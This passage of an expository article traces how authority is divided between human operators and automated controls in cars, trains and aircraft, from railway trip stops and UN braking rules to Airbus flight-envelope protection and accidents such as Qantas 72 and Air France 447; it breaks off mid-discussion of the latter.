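# Human and computer authority in transport, and the changing powers of operators, manufacturers and regulators

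## What authority, control and responsibility mean in automated transport

Authority here means the right or power to make one's decision prevail when a person and a machine disagree about what a vehicle should do. Such disagreements can arise in trains, aircraft, ships and cars, because all of them now carry software that can act without a person or against a person's command. Engineers partly settle who has authority when they design the controls, and courts and public authorities settle other parts of the question, often years later and after an accident.

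A car that brakes by itself is a simple example of automated control. Its driver is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street and has not noticed that the car ahead has stopped. A warning sounds, but the driver does not react. A moment later the car brakes, even though the driver's foot is still on the accelerator.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) governs automatic emergency braking systems in cars and vans in the countries that apply it. If the sensors detect the danger early enough, the system must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes. It must then command a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. The driver can cancel the braking, but only through a "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. If the driver's foot simply stays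 where it was, the braking continues.

The driver has final authority in this car, but the manufacturer decides which movements count as overruling the software, and gives the list to the testing body before the car goes on sale. The driver also cannot switch the system off above 10 km/h. Each country's liability law, rather than a technical rule of this kind, determines who is responsible if the brakes come on for no reason and a lorry runs into the back of the car.

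### Four concepts and a rule that connects them

*Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes ability, authority, control and responsibility, which people conflate in everyday speech.

Ability is the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and perform it. It includes resources such as time. Even a skilled driver who needs more than a second to react lacks the ability to prevent a crash one second away.

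Control means using one's ability to influence a situation so that it develops the way one prefers. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) later added, in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, that influence must pass a threshold before it counts as control. For example, someone who tugs at a steering wheel may not be controlling the car.

In the 2012 scheme, authority is what an actor may do, and the system's designer usually assigns it in advance. Its two layers are the authority to control the vehicle and the authority to change who controls it. For example, software may do all the steering on a motorway but have no right to take control from the driver, only to offer to take over.

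Responsibility is a duty before an event, which gives someone a reason to act, and blame or liability afterwards. Software can bear neither, so Flemisch and colleagues assigned the machine's share to the people and organisations behind it. Usually, developers are responsible for making the machine behave correctly by the standards of the day, and the human operator is responsible for using it as the manual describes.

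Their example is a rider and a horse. The horse is stronger and faster, but the rider has the higher authority, except in an emergency, when the horse may react before the rider has seen the danger. The rider bears most of the responsibility, and the breeder is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the accepted range for horses. A car manufacturer's position is similar to the breeder's, except that the manufacturer can decide in detail how the car will behave.

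The four concepts matter because of the rule that connects them:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

It is unfair to hold anyone responsible for more than they had the authority to decide, and unwise to give anyone authority over more than they can handle. Expressing these limits in symbols suggests more precision than the concepts have. Nobody can measure authority, ability or responsibility in advance, and people assign percentages of responsibility mostly in lawsuits, after the harm has occurred.

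The rule is broken most severely when a machine performs the whole task while the person keeps all the responsibility. Suppose software steers and brakes, the manual makes the driver answerable for everything, and a hazard appears too suddenly for a person to step in. The driver must answer for a harm they could not prevent, while the manufacturer, which could have prevented it by building the car differently, does not have to answer for it. This is an accountability gap, a harm for which no party had both the power to prevent it and the duty to answer for it. Breaking the rule does not always create such a gap. If the law makes the manufacturer answer too, the driver still carries an unfair burden, but the victim can turn to someone who could have prevented the harm.

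In HAVEit, a European research project on cars that share the driving with a person, the researchers deliberately broke their own consistency rule. The software could take over in an emergency too fast for the driver, but the driver kept the power to take control back, even though the driver's ability was lowest at that moment. Flemisch and colleagues explained the exception by the law of the time, which required that a driver could always override the machine. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic had laid down that every driver must be able to control the vehicle at all times. Much of the dispute over automated transport concerns this conflict between the law and the consistency rule, which, read strictly, would favour letting software prevail whenever the person is too slow. Engineers can also frame that choice as a comparison of two probabilities of error.

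A second difficulty is deciding when to judge a person's ability. The 2024 chapter by Flemisch and colleagues discusses an argument from the philosophy of responsibility about a drunk driver. The driver cannot properly perceive the danger or respond to it at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame because they were able to choose earlier, and drank knowing they would drive. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who chose a design years before the crash and to a driver who chose to look at a phone. It applies less strongly to a driver whose attention faded because the machine left them with nothing to do.

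### From a warning to full control

Machines can have different degrees of authority over a vehicle. A warning leaves the decision entirely to the human operator. A soft limit resists the operator's input, but the operator can exceed it by deliberate effort, such as pushing harder on the controls. A self-braking car imposes a soft limit because the driver can override the braking by flooring the accelerator. The operator cannot exceed a hard limit while the software keeps it active. At the highest degree, full control, software performs the task and there may be nobody aboard who can override it.

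Whether a limit is soft or hard can depend on how engineers interpret a single action by the driver. Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. In Japan older drivers are eight times as likely as others to do so, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, and Japan proposed an international rule for systems that detect an obstacle ahead or behind and restrain the sudden acceleration. Under Regulation 152 a floored accelerator is evidence that the driver knows what is happening, but under the pedal-error rule it may be evidence of a mistake. In 2022 Germany's expert told the UN working party that such systems needed regulation because they could override the driver, according to a record on the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The rule took effect on 23 June 2025, according to the treaty records of the United Nations (2024), but GlobalAutoRegs'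 *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026) reported in May 2026 that no vehicle had yet been certified under it.

At the highest level of automation, a vehicle may have no brake pedal for a person to press. J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026) reported in July that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates road safety, had dropped its requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that only software will ever drive. These vehicles must still meet the requirements on stopping distance.

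A vehicle can also move up and down the ladder during a single trip. Trading authority means passing a decision from person to machine, or back, while the vehicle is moving, and it can fail in two ways. Both may steer at once, which mostly annoys the driver. Or neither may be driving, because the driver believes the software is in control when the software has left control to the driver. Flemisch and colleagues judged the second failure more dangerous. In HAVEit, the software therefore gave up control only when there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and force on the wheel or a pedal. If the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alarms, the software brought the car to a safe stop.

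### Who watches and who takes over: levels 0 to 5

Cars have a separate scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels by what the person still has to do, though people often mistake it for a scale of machine power.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when something goes wrong |
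|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Software does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Software | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Software | Software | A person, who must be ready |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software |
| 5 | Software | Software | Software |

Features at levels 1 to 4 work only under conditions the manufacturer has set, such as slow traffic on a motorway. Level 5 would work wherever a human could drive.

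Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance: software helps with steering, braking or both, while a human driver must watch and stays responsible. (SAE uses the phrase for level 1 alone.) The online gloss *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software form an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task, and no person is driving while it is engaged. At level 3 the person may look away but must respond when the system requests it, and must also notice an obvious fault such as a broken suspension. At level 4, a system that cannot continue safely must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without relying on a person.

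The self-braking car is at level 0 because SAE leaves emergency braking out of the scale, as it lasts only a moment and does not change the driver's role. A level 0 car can therefore overrule its driver for a second or two, while a level 2 car that steers for hours must hand back the steering as soon as the driver wants it. The one direct difference in authority between the levels is that the system disengages immediately at the user's request up to level 3, but may delay at levels 4 and 5.

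The manufacturer sets a car's level of automation through the design and instructions, and an outsider cannot determine it by watching the car drive. A driver who stops looking at the road in a level 2 car still has the role of driver. SAE International calls the levels "technical rather than legal", and they do not guarantee that a person can do the job the level assigns. Flemisch and colleagues place an "unsafe valley" between levels 2 and 3. Tan (2026), a computer scientist who uses the car levels as a precedent in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, regards level 2 as the worst arrangement because it invites trust while still requiring the person to catch every failure.

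### Four parties and three kinds of permission

Four parties share power over an automated vehicle. The human operator drives, flies, steers or supervises it, and has immediate control. The operating company, which may be an airline, a railway, a shipping line or a taxi company, controls the schedule and the training, which strongly affect how tired and how well practised the human operator is. The manufacturer controls the design and usually much of the data that the vehicle records. The regulator decides whether the vehicle may run.

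The parties involved vary. A private car has no operating company, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. One company may both write the driving software and run the fleet, and so hold powers that would otherwise be split between two parties.

Apart from the human operator, these parties act mostly in advance. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish direct control, by someone able to react now, from prior control, which works through rules, training and design. Prior control weakens as time passes and situations grow more complex. This may seem to excuse a manufacturer for a crash five years after the sale, but less so if it still updates the car's software. Tan distinguishes who executes a decision from who may change how the machine makes it. A driverless car on the road executes a fixed program, while the company behind it collects data from the fleet, tests a new version in simulation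 and sends it to the vehicles. The company therefore keeps its authority over the vehicles for as long as it updates them.

Regulators grant permission in three main ways. Under type approval, a public authority must approve a design before anyone may sell or use it. Under Regulation 152, for example, the manufacturer applies, describes the system and hands over a representative vehicle, which a technical service then tests. In one test on a dry road, a car approaching a stationary one at 30 km/h must not hit it, but a car approaching at 60 km/h may hit it at up to 35 km/h. If the design passes, the authority issues an approval number, and it can later withdraw the approval. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

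Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards. The United States uses this system for cars. It differs enough from type approval that the new global rules for automated driving systems exist in two versions, as GlobalAutoRegs records: UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement on type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that the United States has joined. UN News (2026) reported their adoption in June, with support from China, the European Union, Japan and the United States among others. The software must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-road trials. Some newer laws also require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated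 use.

Delegated certification lies between the other two and is common in American aviation. The regulator authorises the manufacturer's employees to make findings of compliance on its behalf. They know the design better than any outside inspector could, but the company whose product they are judging pays their salaries.

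## Trains that stop themselves and aircraft that hold a course, 1900s to 1970s

Railways had machines that could override a driver decades before any vehicle carried a computer. The first was the trip stop, a metal arm on the track beside a signal. The arm stands up when the signal shows red. If a train passes anyway, the arm strikes a valve handle under the leading car, which releases air from the brake pipe and applies the emergency brakes whatever the driver does. Bisset and Peterson's *Trip Stop Story, Part 1* traces the first installation to the Boston Elevated Railway in 1900. New York's subway opened with trip stops in 1904.

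The dead man's handle is meant to stop a train if the driver collapses. Steam locomotives carried a fireman as well as a driver, but on the new electric trains the driver worked alone. How It Works' *What is the dead man’s handle?* explains that the driver had to keep a sprung knob on the controller pressed down, and that letting go cut the current and applied the brakes. The handle detects only pressure, which its designers took as a sign that the driver was conscious. That assumption failed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, when a driver had a heart attack and the weight of his legs probably held down the pedal that served the same purpose. The train derailed on a curve at high speed, killing seven people, including the driver.

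### One braking intervention

*The New York Subway*, a 1904 description of the line, gives enough figures to follow a single intervention. Suppose a train is standing just past a signal, and an express with an inattentive driver comes up behind it at 35 mph (56 km/h).

1. The wheels of the standing train connect the two rails and divert the current from a relay. The two signals behind the train turn red, and a trip stop rises at the farther one.
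2. The express passes a yellow caution light, and its driver does not slow down.
3. The express passes the farther red signal. The arm opens the valve and the brakes apply.
4. From 35 mph on level track, the express needs 465 feet (142 metres) to stop.
5. The engineers had put at least 697 feet between the two red signals, which is the braking distance plus 50 per cent. The express stops about 230 feet short of the train ahead.

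Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the extra 50 per cent would be just enough for a train travelling at 43 mph. The trip stop did not measure speed, so its safety depended on the engineers' calculation of the highest speed a train could reach at each point on the line.

That was workable on a subway where the trains were much alike, and much less so on a main line that carried both expresses and heavy freight. Speed supervision deals with the difference. Equipment on the train compares its actual speed with the highest speed from which it could still slow down in time:

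$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_t^2 + 2ad}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the next restriction, $v_t$ is the speed allowed there, and $a$ is the braking rate. At the New York braking rate of about 0.86 metres per second squared, a train 142 metres from a stopping point may travel at up to 56 km/h, and at half that distance, up to 40 km/h. If the driver exceeds the curve and ignores any warning, the equipment applies the brakes. Engineers call this automatic train protection, a system that enforces speed limits and train spacing but leaves the driver free to go slower.

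### The alert engineman

In 1906 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railways, to investigate automatic control of trains. In June 1922 the commission ordered 49 railways to fit automatic stop or speed-control devices on part of their main lines by January 1925. It had investigated 80 collisions, which killed 416 people, where drivers had failed to see or obey automatic signals.

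The railways wanted a device that an alert engineman, as Americans called the driver, could prevent from braking. The commission refused, reasoning that an automatic stop was meant to remove human judgment. Two years later it changed its mind, as *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924) records. Railway managers and employees' representatives had both testified that an automatic stop could be unsafe for a long freight train. Two railways had also used devices of the kind the railways wanted, one since 1914 and the other since 1917, without an accident attributable to them.

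Commissioner Esch dissented because the change let drivers pass stop signals on their own judgment, and many collisions had happened that way. Commissioner McManamy replied that drivers rarely disobeyed a signal they had seen. They missed signals because of fog, smoke, illness or distraction, and a driver who had missed one would not act to keep the brakes from applying.

McManamy's argument holds only if pressing a control proves that a driver has understood the danger. A century later, UN Regulation 152 rests on a similar assumption about a driver who floors the accelerator. British experience gives Esch some support. The Automatic Warning System, which spread from the 1950s, applied the brakes unless the driver acknowledged a warning. At Purley in south London in 1989, a driver acknowledged the warnings but still passed a red signal, and five people died in the collision.

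Cost also shaped the American outcome. Railways' estimates ranged from $530 per locomotive for a simple stop to $3,400 for equipment that controlled the train continuously, and in 1924 the commission suspended its order for 42 mostly smaller railways. In 1925 a newspaper reported, under the headline *Eliminating the Engineer*, that 45 railways had equipped or were equipping more than 5,000 miles of track. The engineer remained in the cab, however, and the equipment sometimes failed. After a rear-end collision in Iowa injured 11 people in 1942, the Interstate Commerce Commission (1943) blamed a malfunction of the automatic control and a failure to enforce and obey operating rules. Congress first required a comprehensive system, which American law calls positive train control, in 2008, according to *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control*.

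### Why a train could overrule its driver and an aircraft could not

Railways could accept these devices early because the machine needed only the power to stop the train. An unnecessary stop usually delays a train by a few minutes, while a missed one can kill hundreds of people. Engineers could therefore design the equipment so that a broken wire or lost current also stopped the train, and the 1922 specifications required this as far as possible. In *New form of teamwork*, an article for the European Union's rail agency (ERA), the psychologist Michèle Rieth uses the railway motto "A standing train is a safe train" to explain why signalling is more automated than air traffic control. Stopping can also be dangerous, however, and the American railways feared stops in tunnels and on bridges, and sudden braking of heavy trains on slopes.

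Unlike a train, an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot in France in 1914. A spinning gyroscope kept its orientation when the aircraft tilted, and the mechanism used the difference to move the control surfaces until the aircraft was level again. Later autopilots could hold a heading and an altitude, but they could not detect mountains or other aircraft, and a fault could put the aircraft into a dive.

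The safe fallback was therefore a human pilot with working controls. US airworthiness rules of the 1960s required that pilots of large aircraft be able to disengage the autopilot quickly and positively, with a release button on each control wheel. They also required that an autopilot malfunction not create dangerous loads or a dangerous change of path if the pilot began to correct it within a reasonable time, which depended on the pilot noticing it.

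### The law's last word

The law of the period also put a person in charge. Under the US rule now numbered 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The rule settles disputes between the pilot and other people, such as air traffic controllers or the airline's management. It does not cover how manufacturers build the controls, so the separate requirement for a disconnect button mattered.

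A ship's master had similar authority by long custom, and generally kept it even when a local pilot gave the steering orders. The shipowner could dismiss the master afterwards, so this authority was less secure in practice than in law. In 1979 the UN's maritime organisation asked governments to protect masters from owners' pressure over safety decisions. The 1974 Safety of Life at Sea convention allowed automatic steering in crowded waters or fog only if the crew could take over immediately.

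Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver and gave the driver a duty to control it. Article 13 required the driver to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so as to take proper care and perform any manoeuvre required. In a car without automation, these articles fitted the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, because the driver had the means to fulfil the duty. Governments have since amended the convention, which the United States never joined.

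### The first theories of dividing the work

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared people with machines. They wrote that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing many things at once.

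Engineers often read Fitts's list as a method for assigning each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. Rieth describes the result as the "left-over principle", in which people get whatever the technology cannot yet do, often passive and monotonous work that dulls their attention. The list does not account for how automating some tasks affects people's work on the rest. It also does not settle whether the person or the machine prevails when they disagree. Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than many of their followers, and warned against assuming that people could watch a complex machine and take over when it broke down.

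Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did address who decides. Their 1978 report concerned undersea robots that people controlled from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation:

| Level | The computer's part |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out, at most, what the person has decided |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Also suggests an option |
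| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the person time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and then reports |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report |

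The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, where the person's silence starts to count as consent instead of refusal. But the scale describes a single decision and leaves out who is responsible for the result. It also combines gathering information, choosing and acting, which Sheridan separated in a later paper with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. A trip stop has no obvious place on the scale, because it leaves the driver in control on almost every journey but brakes the train automatically if it passes a stop signal.

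### Driverless metros and Washington's return to automation

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, while a person in the cab worked the doors and started the train. Lille opened a metro with no driver aboard in 1983. Such lines can run on closed tracks, and many have platform doors that keep people and objects off the rails, so the software has far less to recognise than it would on a road. The project director of Honolulu's driverless line told the Associated Press that it has run since 2023 without a crash or injury linked to automation (KSL, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*).

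Washington's Metro, which opened in 1976, combines automatic train operation, which drives the train, with automatic train protection, which limits its speed and keeps trains apart. On 22 June 2009 an automatically driven train hit a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's driver. According to NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the federal accident investigators' report, a stray electrical signal had the same effect as the signal for an empty track, so the system did not detect the train ahead. The undetected train received no speed command, and the fail-safe rule stopped it. Because the system still treated the track as empty, it commanded the train behind to run at 55 mph, and that train hit the stopped one about 48 seconds later. Investigators found the emergency brake button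 pressed.

The transit authority had devised a better test for such faults after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of it. After the crash, the authority had drivers control the speed of all trains manually, but they still relied on the kind of protection that had failed. Randy Clarke, the authority's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the self-driving function had nothing to do with the crash, which agrees with the NTSB's finding on the technical cause.

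Automatic operation returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the whole network on 15 June 2025. WMATA, the transit authority, gave smoother rides, punctuality and lower costs as its reasons in *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025). Drivers stay in the cab, watch the track and close the doors, and drive manually in bad weather or when people are working on the line. A year later, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reported that the average passenger's trip had fallen from 25 to 23.5 minutes and the operating cost per mile from $13.25 to $12.38. No train in automatic operation had passed a red signal since the full return.

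Trains overshot platforms more often under automatic operation. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reported about 220 overruns in the first months of automatic operation on the Red Line, compared with 144 on the entire network in 2023. The independent Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) blocked expansion in April 2025 (Trains, *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*, 2025), but later approved it one line at a time after software changes and checks on drivers. The commission's annual report (WMSC, 2026) warned that an overrunning train could hit track workers or leave passengers unable to escape to the platform. The transit authority reported 7.5 overruns a day for June 2026, about 19 times the 2023 rate if both counts use the same definition.

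A driver whose train has lost its speed commands can still switch the protection off, but needs a traffic controller's permission, must let the passengers off, and may then normally go no faster than 15 mph. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) examined four such cases from one evening in February. In three, the controller neither had the train emptied nor imposed the speed limit. Two days later, a driver with the protection switched off passed a red signal while exceeding the restricted speed. WMSC counted six red-signal overruns in the first 98 days of 2026, against 12 in all of 2025, and called the increase statistically significant. But at the 2025 rate, chance alone would produce at least six overruns in about one of every nine 98-day periods.

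In April 2026 the authority's board backed a $913 million plan to fit the Red Line with new signalling and platform doors at all 27 stations (Streetsblog USA, *The Simple Design Change That Could Open the Doors to Automated Rail*, 2026). Trains could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033 if the project passes safety certification. John Samuelsen, who leads the Transport Workers Union, objects that passengers would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. In January 2015 a Metro train stopped in a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza as smoke filled it, and a passenger died, although the train had a driver aboard. Clarke says the authority will still need staff to respond to emergencies.

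## Aircraft computers that can refuse a pilot's command, from 1988

In the 1970s, an airline pilot who disconnected the autopilot controlled the aircraft directly. The control column moved cables or hydraulic valves, which moved the hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. Nothing in this linkage prevented the pilot from flying too slowly or rolling too far. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls instead send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move, even when the autopilot is off.

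Concorde used an early analogue form of fly-by-wire, but the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner whose computers enforced a full set of limits on the pilot. Wires weigh less than the cables and pulleys they replace, and SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, a reference article on aviation safety, says designers can build a lighter structure if software keeps pilots from overstressing it. Hard limits were therefore attractive for economic reasons as well as for safety.

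### Normal, alternate and direct law

A control law is the rule the computers use to convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law applies on almost every flight. Under normal law, the pilot pulls the stick back to request a load factor, the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's weight, which equals 1 in level flight. If the pilot lets go, the computers hold a load factor of 1 and the aircraft stays on its path.

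After certain failures the computers switch to alternate law, which has fewer limits. After further failures they switch to direct law, in which the surfaces simply follow the stick. These are the limits on the Airbus A330, whose laws closely resemble the A320's:

| Limit | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps retracted | −1 to +2.5 | −1 to +2.5 | None |
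| Bank | 67° | 67° or none, depending on the failure | None |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down | None | None |
| Angle of attack | Just below the stall | No hard limit; stall warning | No hard limit; stall warning |

The bank limit follows from the load limit. To hold its height in a turn at bank angle $\varphi$, an aircraft needs a load factor of $1/\cos\varphi$, which reaches 2.5 at about 66 degrees.

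The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the airflow separates and much of the lift disappears. This is a stall. The highest load factor that the wings can produce therefore depends on speed:

$$n_{\max} = \left(\frac{V}{V_s}\right)^2$$

Here $V_s$ is the aircraft's stall speed in level flight. The wings can produce a load factor of 2.5 only above about $1.6V_s$. A pilot who pulls hard reaches the angle-of-attack limit below that speed and the load limit above it.

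If a pilot flying slowly sees a hill ahead and pulls the stick fully back, the nose rises and the angle of attack grows. Once the angle passes a threshold that Airbus calls alpha-prot, the autopilot disconnects if it was on, and the stick's position now sets a target angle of attack instead of a load factor. With the stick fully back, the target is alpha-max, slightly below the stalling angle. The automatic throttle can also apply full power. The pilot can hold the stick against its stop without stalling the wings. But BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, explained in 2012 that the aircraft will descend in this state if the engines do not give enough thrust for level flight.

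An Air France crew met that condition in the A320's first summer in service. On 26 June 1988 they flew low and slowly past an air show at Habsheim in eastern France and applied power too late. The captain pulled back on the sidestick. The aircraft did not stall, but it sank into the trees beyond the runway, killing three of the 136 people aboard.

### Airbus and Boeing on the pilot's authority

Bernard Ziegler, a test pilot who became Airbus's head of engineering, was the main advocate of hard limits. Airbus argued that protection "liberates the pilot from uncertainty", the journal *Science* reported in 1989. Hardly any airline pilots have flown a manoeuvre at the limit of 2.5 times gravity. Pilots who had to dodge another aircraft would normally approach that limit cautiously, for fear of losing control or breaking something, and would waste seconds. In an A320, a startled pilot can immediately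 move the stick to its stop and get the strongest manoeuvre the aircraft can safely make.

Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, which entered service in 1995. Its published design philosophy begins, "The pilot is the final authority for the operation of the airplane." American law already gave pilots final authority over other people, and Boeing extended that authority to cover the computers. If a 777 pilot banks too steeply or flies too slowly, motors make the controls harder to move. A pilot who pushes or pulls harder can still exceed the limit. In the philosophy's words, as quoted by SKYbrary, "the ability to do so is not precluded". Pilots can also disconnect the main flight computers with a switch.

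Critics of hard limits often cite China Airlines flight 006. In 1985 this Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew recovered by pulling roughly twice the load for which Boeing had designed the aircraft, damaging the tail but saving everyone aboard. An A320's computers would have prevented that pull. Airbus replied that the computers would also have kept the aircraft from rolling over. Both statements can be true, so the choice depends on how often pilots need to exceed a limit, how often they exceed one by mistake, and how often the computers are wrong.

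In 1991 Charles Billings, a physician and researcher at NASA, set out the best-known theoretical case for the pilots' side. His principles of human-centred automation start from the premise that pilots are responsible for a flight's safety and so must be in command. To command effectively, pilots must take an active part, know what the automation is doing and be able to monitor it. The automation must behave predictably and monitor the pilots in turn. It must also have information about what the pilots intend to do, and they must have information about what it is set to do.

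Sheridan, co-author of the ten levels of automation, asked in 1995 whether "human centered automation" was an oxymoron. People used the phrase for several aims that can conflict, and giving a person final authority may not be safest when there is no time to think. Billings's first step also has a gap. If responsibility must not exceed authority, a designer who limits the pilot's authority can restore the balance by taking on some of the responsibility. Airbus limited the pilot's authority, but the law still made the pilot in command responsible for the flight. Billings's demands for information and predictability are harder to dispute, and they apply to soft limits too. Boeing itself violated them with the 737 MAX, whose software repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

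### When the limit acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings. Some put the angle of attack at about 50 degrees, far beyond the stall. Airbus had foreseen such spikes, so when a reading jumped, the flight computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it as a valid reading.

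That happened twice within three minutes. The computers applied the stall protection and a related function, and pushed the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. The accident injured 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found a design limitation in the software, and Airbus rewrote the filter. The bureau never established why the air data unit had failed. It knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340.

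The data problem on Lufthansa flight 1829 lasted much longer. As the A321 climbed out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in nearly the same position. The computers rejected the third sensor's correct readings because they differed from those of the other two. The threshold for stall protection falls as an aircraft flies faster, and at about 31,000 feet it dropped below the frozen value. Stall protection then lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

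According to the German investigators, the crew stopped the descent but had to keep pulling on the stick just to fly level. After exchanging messages with Lufthansa's engineers on the ground, they switched off one of the air data units. This put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the limit. Nobody was hurt. The following month, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered a new emergency procedure telling crews to switch off two of the three units in such a case.

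Airbus pilots can escape a hard limit by disabling the equipment that supports it. This gives them what Flemisch and colleagues called the authority to change who controls the vehicle, but only if they know which switch to use and have time. The Lufthansa crew were high enough to have time to ask for help. A 777 pilot in the same position could instead have pulled against a heavy control column.

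### The Hudson landing and the accident statistics

Supporters of hard limits most often cite US Airways flight 1549. On 15 January 2009 an A320 hit geese just after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB credited him with keeping the computers in normal law by starting the auxiliary generator early. In the last 150 feet the aircraft was slow enough to trigger stall protection, so he could pull the stick fully back without stalling.

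The NTSB also found that the protection kept the aircraft from reaching its maximum angle of attack, because a function that damps oscillations weakened Sullenberger's last nose-up commands. The aircraft hit the water at a descent rate of 12.5 feet per second, while the design's certification had assumed 3.5. Sullenberger has argued that the software denied him a slightly gentler landing. He may be right, but without the limit he would have had to judge for himself how close the aircraft was to a stall, a few seconds before it hit the water.

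Single flights cannot show which philosophy is safer overall. Airbus publishes accident statistics by generation of aircraft. The fourth generation, which has fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection, has a lower rate of fatal accidents than the third, which has electronic displays but mostly conventional controls. The gap is especially wide for loss of control in flight. These figures compare aircraft with and without protection, but they cannot show whether hard limits are safer than soft ones, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 in the fourth generation along with its own aircraft. The two generations also differ in age, warning systems and the airlines that fly them. A direct comparison of Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire fleets would be based on only a handful of crashes.

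### Air France 447

On the Qantas and Lufthansa flights, the computers continued to enforce a limit that they should have dropped. On Air France flight 447, the computers removed the limits as designed, and the crew then stalled the aircraft, which could not have happened in normal law.

The A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Shortly after 2:00 universal time on 1 June, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The co-pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the other was 37 and had 6,547.

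An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. At 2:10:05 ice crystals blocked them. The flight computers normally use the middle of three airspeeds. If one differs too much from the other two, they reject it, and if the remaining two then disagree, they reject those as well. The computers also check for a fall of more than 30 knots within a second, a sign that several probes have iced up at the same time. They detected such a fall and switched to a form of alternate law without stall protection. The autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnected.

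According to the BEA, the aircraft would have stayed almost level without any pull on the stick, and needed only moderate corrections in roll. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side almost to its stops and pulled it back. Within seconds the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The other pilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough.

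Little in the cockpit helped the pilots work out what had happened. Messages listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but did not show that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The display bars that guide a pilot's steering disappeared and reappeared, at one point indicating a climb. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

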